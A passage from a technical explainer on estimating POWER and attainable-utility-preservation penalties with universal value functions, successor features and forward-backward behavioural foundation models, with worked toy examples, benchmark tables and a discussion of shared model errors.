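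Agents need less experience if they reuse it across goals, because an action has the same effects whatever the goal is. This is why the gridworld agents could update all 31 of their tables after every step. In *Multi-Reward Best Policy Identification*, Russo and Vannella (2024) calculate how much experience an agent needs to find the best policy for every reward function in a known set. For a given way of exploring, their bound depends on the hardest reward function in the set, not on the sum over all of them. A larger random set is more likely to contain a hard one, under which two actions are almost equally good, but this matters little for POWER because choosing either action gives almost the same value. The agent still has to compute and store a value function for each goal.

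### Universal value functions

A universal value function is a single network that takes the state and a description of the goal as inputs. After training on enough goals, it can estimate values for goals it was not trained on. *Universal Successor Representations for Transfer Reinforcement Learning* (2018) says that this is difficult unless the method uses similarities between the goals. For example, the goal "reach row 3, column 5" has a short description, and its values are close to those for "reach row 3, column 6". Independent uniform rewards have no description shorter than the full list of rewards, so a network has little to generalise from.

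Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli suggested that their correlation hypothesis might also explain why Schaul's network worked. But such a network could miss the small differences between neighbouring states that AUP relies on.

### Successor features

Barreto, Dabney and colleagues (2016), in *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, separate what will happen from how much the agent wants it. In a simple version of their method, a short list of features φ describes each state, and a goal is a list of weights w, one for each feature. The reward is the weighted sum

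R(s) = φ(s) · w,

where the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. For a fixed policy, the successor features ψ are the discounted totals of each feature that the agent can expect to collect:

ψ(s, a) = E[φ(s₀) + γφ(s₁) + γ²φ(s₂) + …], starting in s with action a.

The weights stay the same over time, so we can take them outside the sum:

Q(s, a, R) = ψ(s, a) · w.

Suppose that at each step a visitor gets 1 unit of food and no quiet at the station, or 0.2 units of food and 1 unit of quiet at the museum. With γ = 0.9, staying at the station forever has successor features (10, 0). Walking to the museum and staying there has successor features (1, 0) + 9 × (0.2, 1) = (2.8, 9).

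| Weight on food | Weight on quiet | Value of staying | Value of walking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 3.00 | 7.14 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 9.00 | 3.42 |

Each new goal takes a few multiplications and no further training. Turner and colleagues write average optimal value in the same form, as

E[the largest, over policies, of f · r],

where r lists the reward of every state and f lists the discounted number of visits to every state under one policy. These are successor features with one feature for each state. At the station, staying has f = (10, 0) and walking has f = (1, 9). Averaging the larger of the two products over uniform rewards gives 6.5, the station's average optimal value from the first section.

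This calculation is exact because no other policy at the station is better than both of these. In a larger world, no one could list all the policies that might be best for some goal. Barreto and colleagues instead store the successor features of a few policies. For a new goal, the agent evaluates every stored policy and picks the action with the highest value under any of them. If every stored Q-value is within ε of the truth, the agent achieves at least the value of the best stored policy minus 2ε/(1 − γ). At SafeLife's discount rate of 0.97, an error of 0.1 could lower the value by up to 6.7, when a reward of 1 at every step adds up to only 33. The guarantee also doesn't account for better policies that are missing from the collection. If no stored policy visits one corner of the map, the agent may do badly on every goal there.

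*Predictive representations* (2024) describes how a universal successor feature approximator avoids a fixed collection. This network takes an encoding of a policy as input and returns that policy's successor features.

### Forward-backward representations

Successor features require someone to choose or learn the features beforehand. Touati and Ollivier (2021), in *Learning One Representation to Optimize All Rewards*, learn them from the environment's transitions, without rewards. They train a forward network F, which takes a state s, an action a and a code z that stands for a goal, and a backward network B, which takes a state s′ the agent might visit later. The product F(s, a, z) · B(s′) estimates how much discounted time the agent will spend in s′, relative to how common s′ is in the training data.

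When a reward function arrives, the agent computes its code by averaging over states from the data:

z = average of R(s′) × B(s′).

The value of an action is then F(s, a, z) · z, and the agent takes the action with the highest value. Touati and Ollivier prove that this policy is optimal for any reward function if training is perfect.

*A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calls the method "pseudo reward-free" because it needs task codes during training. The choice of codes determines which goals the networks are trained on, before anyone draws a reward from D.

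### Results on unseen rewards in 2025 and 2026

Researchers now call large models of this kind behavioural foundation models. They test a model "zero-shot" by giving it a new reward function and running the policy it returns without further training. *BFM-Zero* (2025) did this on a real Unitree G1 humanoid robot, using one model to follow rewards for moving at a given speed, raising the robot's wrists to a given height, and sitting or crouching. In simulation, *Zero-Shot Whole-Body Humanoid Control via Behavioral Foundation Models* (2025) compared one model with agents trained separately for each task. Human raters judged that the single model reached target poses more often, although its more human-like movement sometimes earned less reward.

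In *Can We Really Learn One Representation to Optimize All Rewards?*, Zheng, Jayanth and Eysenbach (2026) ran a broader comparison, reimplementing seven methods because earlier papers had reported inconsistent results on the same benchmarks. One of the seven was their own one-step version of the forward-backward method, which learns F and B only for the policy that collected the data, then improves on that policy once.

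The table shows six of the ten test domains. The first three come from ExORL, where the highest possible return is 1,000. The other three come from OGBench, where the score is the percentage of attempts that succeed.

| Domain | Forward-backward | One-step version | Best of the seven |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-legged walker | 400 | 379 | 619 |
| Cheetah | 271 | 378 | 378 |
| Four-legged robot | 246 | 645 | 645 |
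| Large maze | 25% | 30% | 34% |
| Moving a cube | 2% | 3% | 30% |
| Arranging a scene | 6% | 8% | 19% |

No method was best in every domain, and on cube and scene tasks even the best one usually failed. The best methods in the maze, cube and scene domains learn a measure of distance to a goal, which suits those tasks. Averages like these are good results for agents that never trained on the task, but they are far from the optimal values in the definition of POWER.

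### High returns from poor values

A behavioural foundation model can serve as the function pol in suboptimal POWER, because it turns a reward function into a policy without a new training run. In *Tackling the Zero-Shot RL Loss Directly*, Ollivier (2025) writes the usual benchmark score as the expected return over a distribution of rewards and of starting states. Apart from the normalisation and the reward of the current state, this score is suboptimal POWER averaged over starting states.

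A researcher could measure it at one state by running the policy for each goal. At γ = 0.97, about 230 steps cover 99.9% of the discounted weight, so a thousand goals would take 230,000 steps if the world is deterministic. That is less than a quarter of the number of steps used to learn one auxiliary reward in SafeLife. But AUP needs values for two actions at every training step, so it would have to read them directly from the model.

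The two approaches can give very different answers, and the one-step method shows why. Its values describe the policy that collected the data. Suppose this policy chose at random between staying and walking in the town with the station and museum. For a given goal, the learned value of the better action at the station is

R(station) + 0.9 × the higher reward + 8.1 × the average reward,

because the random policy takes over after one step. With uniform rewards this averages 5.15. The jammed waiting room is worth 5 and the station's true average is 6.5, so the learned values show only a tenth of the station's advantage. Yet an agent that always takes the action with the higher learned value behaves optimally in this town, and would earn the full 6.5. A high benchmark score therefore doesn't establish that the values behind it are accurate enough for AUP.

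The original forward-backward method is meant to learn optimal values but may not succeed. Zheng and colleagues tested it in a world with three states, where the agent starts in one and can stay or move to either of two dead ends. With independent uniform rewards, POWER is 3/4 at the start and 1/2 at each dead end. After 100,000 training steps, the method's predictions of future visits still had an error of about 0.04, and its policies were not optimal. The one-step version's errors fell below one in ten million within 40,000 steps, but its task was easier because it involved only a single fixed policy. Zheng and colleagues attribute the original method's difficulty to a circular dependence in which the policy depends on F and F has to predict where that policy leads.

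### Rewards the features cannot represent

These models can handle thousands of goals with little computation, but they can represent only some of the differences between those goals. According to *Improving Zero-Shot Offline RL via Behavioral Task Sampling* (2026), the forward-backward policy is guaranteed to be optimal only for rewards that are weighted sums of the features. *Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Features and Generalised Policy Improvement* (2018) shows that some weaker guarantees extend to other rewards. Zheng and colleagues prove that an exact forward-backward representation needs at least as many features as there are pairs of states and actions, so a world with 1,000 states and five actions would need at least 5,000. With fewer features, the error in optimal value is arbitrarily large for some reward functions, and a bigger network with the same number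 of features would not remove it.

Independent random rewards are approximated worst by a weighted sum of features. If a model has 50 features for 1,000 equally common states, the closest such sum keeps on average only 5% of the reward's variance. The model then finds a policy for that sum. Ollivier proves that for Gaussian rewards drawn independently for each state, this is the best policy available to a model that receives only the reward's code. Many different rewards have the same code, so the model gives them the same policy.

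His analysis of a model with a single feature shows how much this can hide. Suppose the agent can go to any state and stay there, and γ is close to 1. For any Gaussian distribution of rewards, the best single feature ignores all but two states, and the agent goes to whichever of the two has the higher reward. With uniform rewards, this would earn an average reward of 2/3 per step, even in a world with a thousand states and a true POWER of 0.999. If the other 998 states disappeared, the estimate would still be 2/3.

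Models can also easily miss a goal that depends on one rare thing. Many encode a reward as the weighted sum of features with the smallest average squared error over all states. If one state in a thousand has a reward of 1 and the rest have 0, a sum that is 0 everywhere has an average squared error of only 0.001 but omits the goal. *Task Inference Beyond Least Squares in Behavioral Foundation Models* (2026) identifies inaccurate reconstruction of high rewards as one reason zero-shot policies fall short, and proposes a correction that adds little computation.

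As a remedy, Ollivier suggests training the features directly for the expected rewards, including mixtures of dense random rewards and single-target goals. Robot designers rarely know which tasks will come up, but someone estimating POWER has already chosen D, so this method would suit POWER estimation better than features learned for general use. Ollivier provides algorithms and proofs but no experiments.

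SafeLife's encoder rewards would be a convenient first test, because those from longer codes were already weighted sums. For any one policy, 64 successor features would give the value of every reward that a 64-number code can produce. Nobody appears to have published an attempt at this, or any other use of universal value functions, successor features or forward-backward models to estimate POWER or AUP penalties. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) adapts AUP's penalty into a control protocol for AI agents, in which designers choose the auxiliary evaluators instead of sampling them from a distribution of goals.

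### Errors that all the goals share

With separate networks, at least some of the errors are independent and average out over many goals. When one model supplies every value, a mistake about one part of the world affects every goal that depends on that part.

Suppose the visitor's model has little data on the museum and underestimates how much quiet it offers. It assigns walking the successor features (2.8, 6) instead of (2.8, 9). If the weights on food and quiet are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, the true average optimal value at the station is 6.86, but the model's average is 5.83. Drawing more goals doesn't correct this error, because the estimate converges to 5.83.

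| Goals drawn | Standard error from sampling | Error from the model | Typical total error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.51 | 1.03 | 1.15 |
| 200 | 0.16 | 1.03 | 1.04 |
| 2,000 | 0.05 | 1.03 | 1.03 |

With 2,000 goals, reporting only the standard error would overstate the estimate's precision by a factor of 20. For AUP, the same mistake could make hundreds of goals look like independent evidence that an action is harmful, although their values would all share one error.

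Zheng and colleagues use a check that doesn't require knowing the correct answers. Multiplying a reward function by a positive number and adding a constant should change its optimal values in a predictable way and leave the best policy the same. In their three-state world, the forward-backward model failed this check slightly. A model can also pass and still be inaccurate. The museum model passes, except for the added constant, because its error scales with the reward.

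A more reliable approach is to solve a few of the sampled goals accurately and use them to correct the model. The researcher averages the model's values over thousands of goals, then adds the average difference between the accurate and modelled values on the accurately solved goals. In the museum example, 20 accurately solved goals would give a standard error of 0.55 by themselves. Using them to correct the model's average over 2,000 other goals reduces the standard error to 0.24 and removes the bias. Matching that precision without the model would take about 100 accurately solved goals. The correction depends on the accuracy of the separate solutions. If the agents used for those solutions also failed to explore the museum, the estimate would remain too low.
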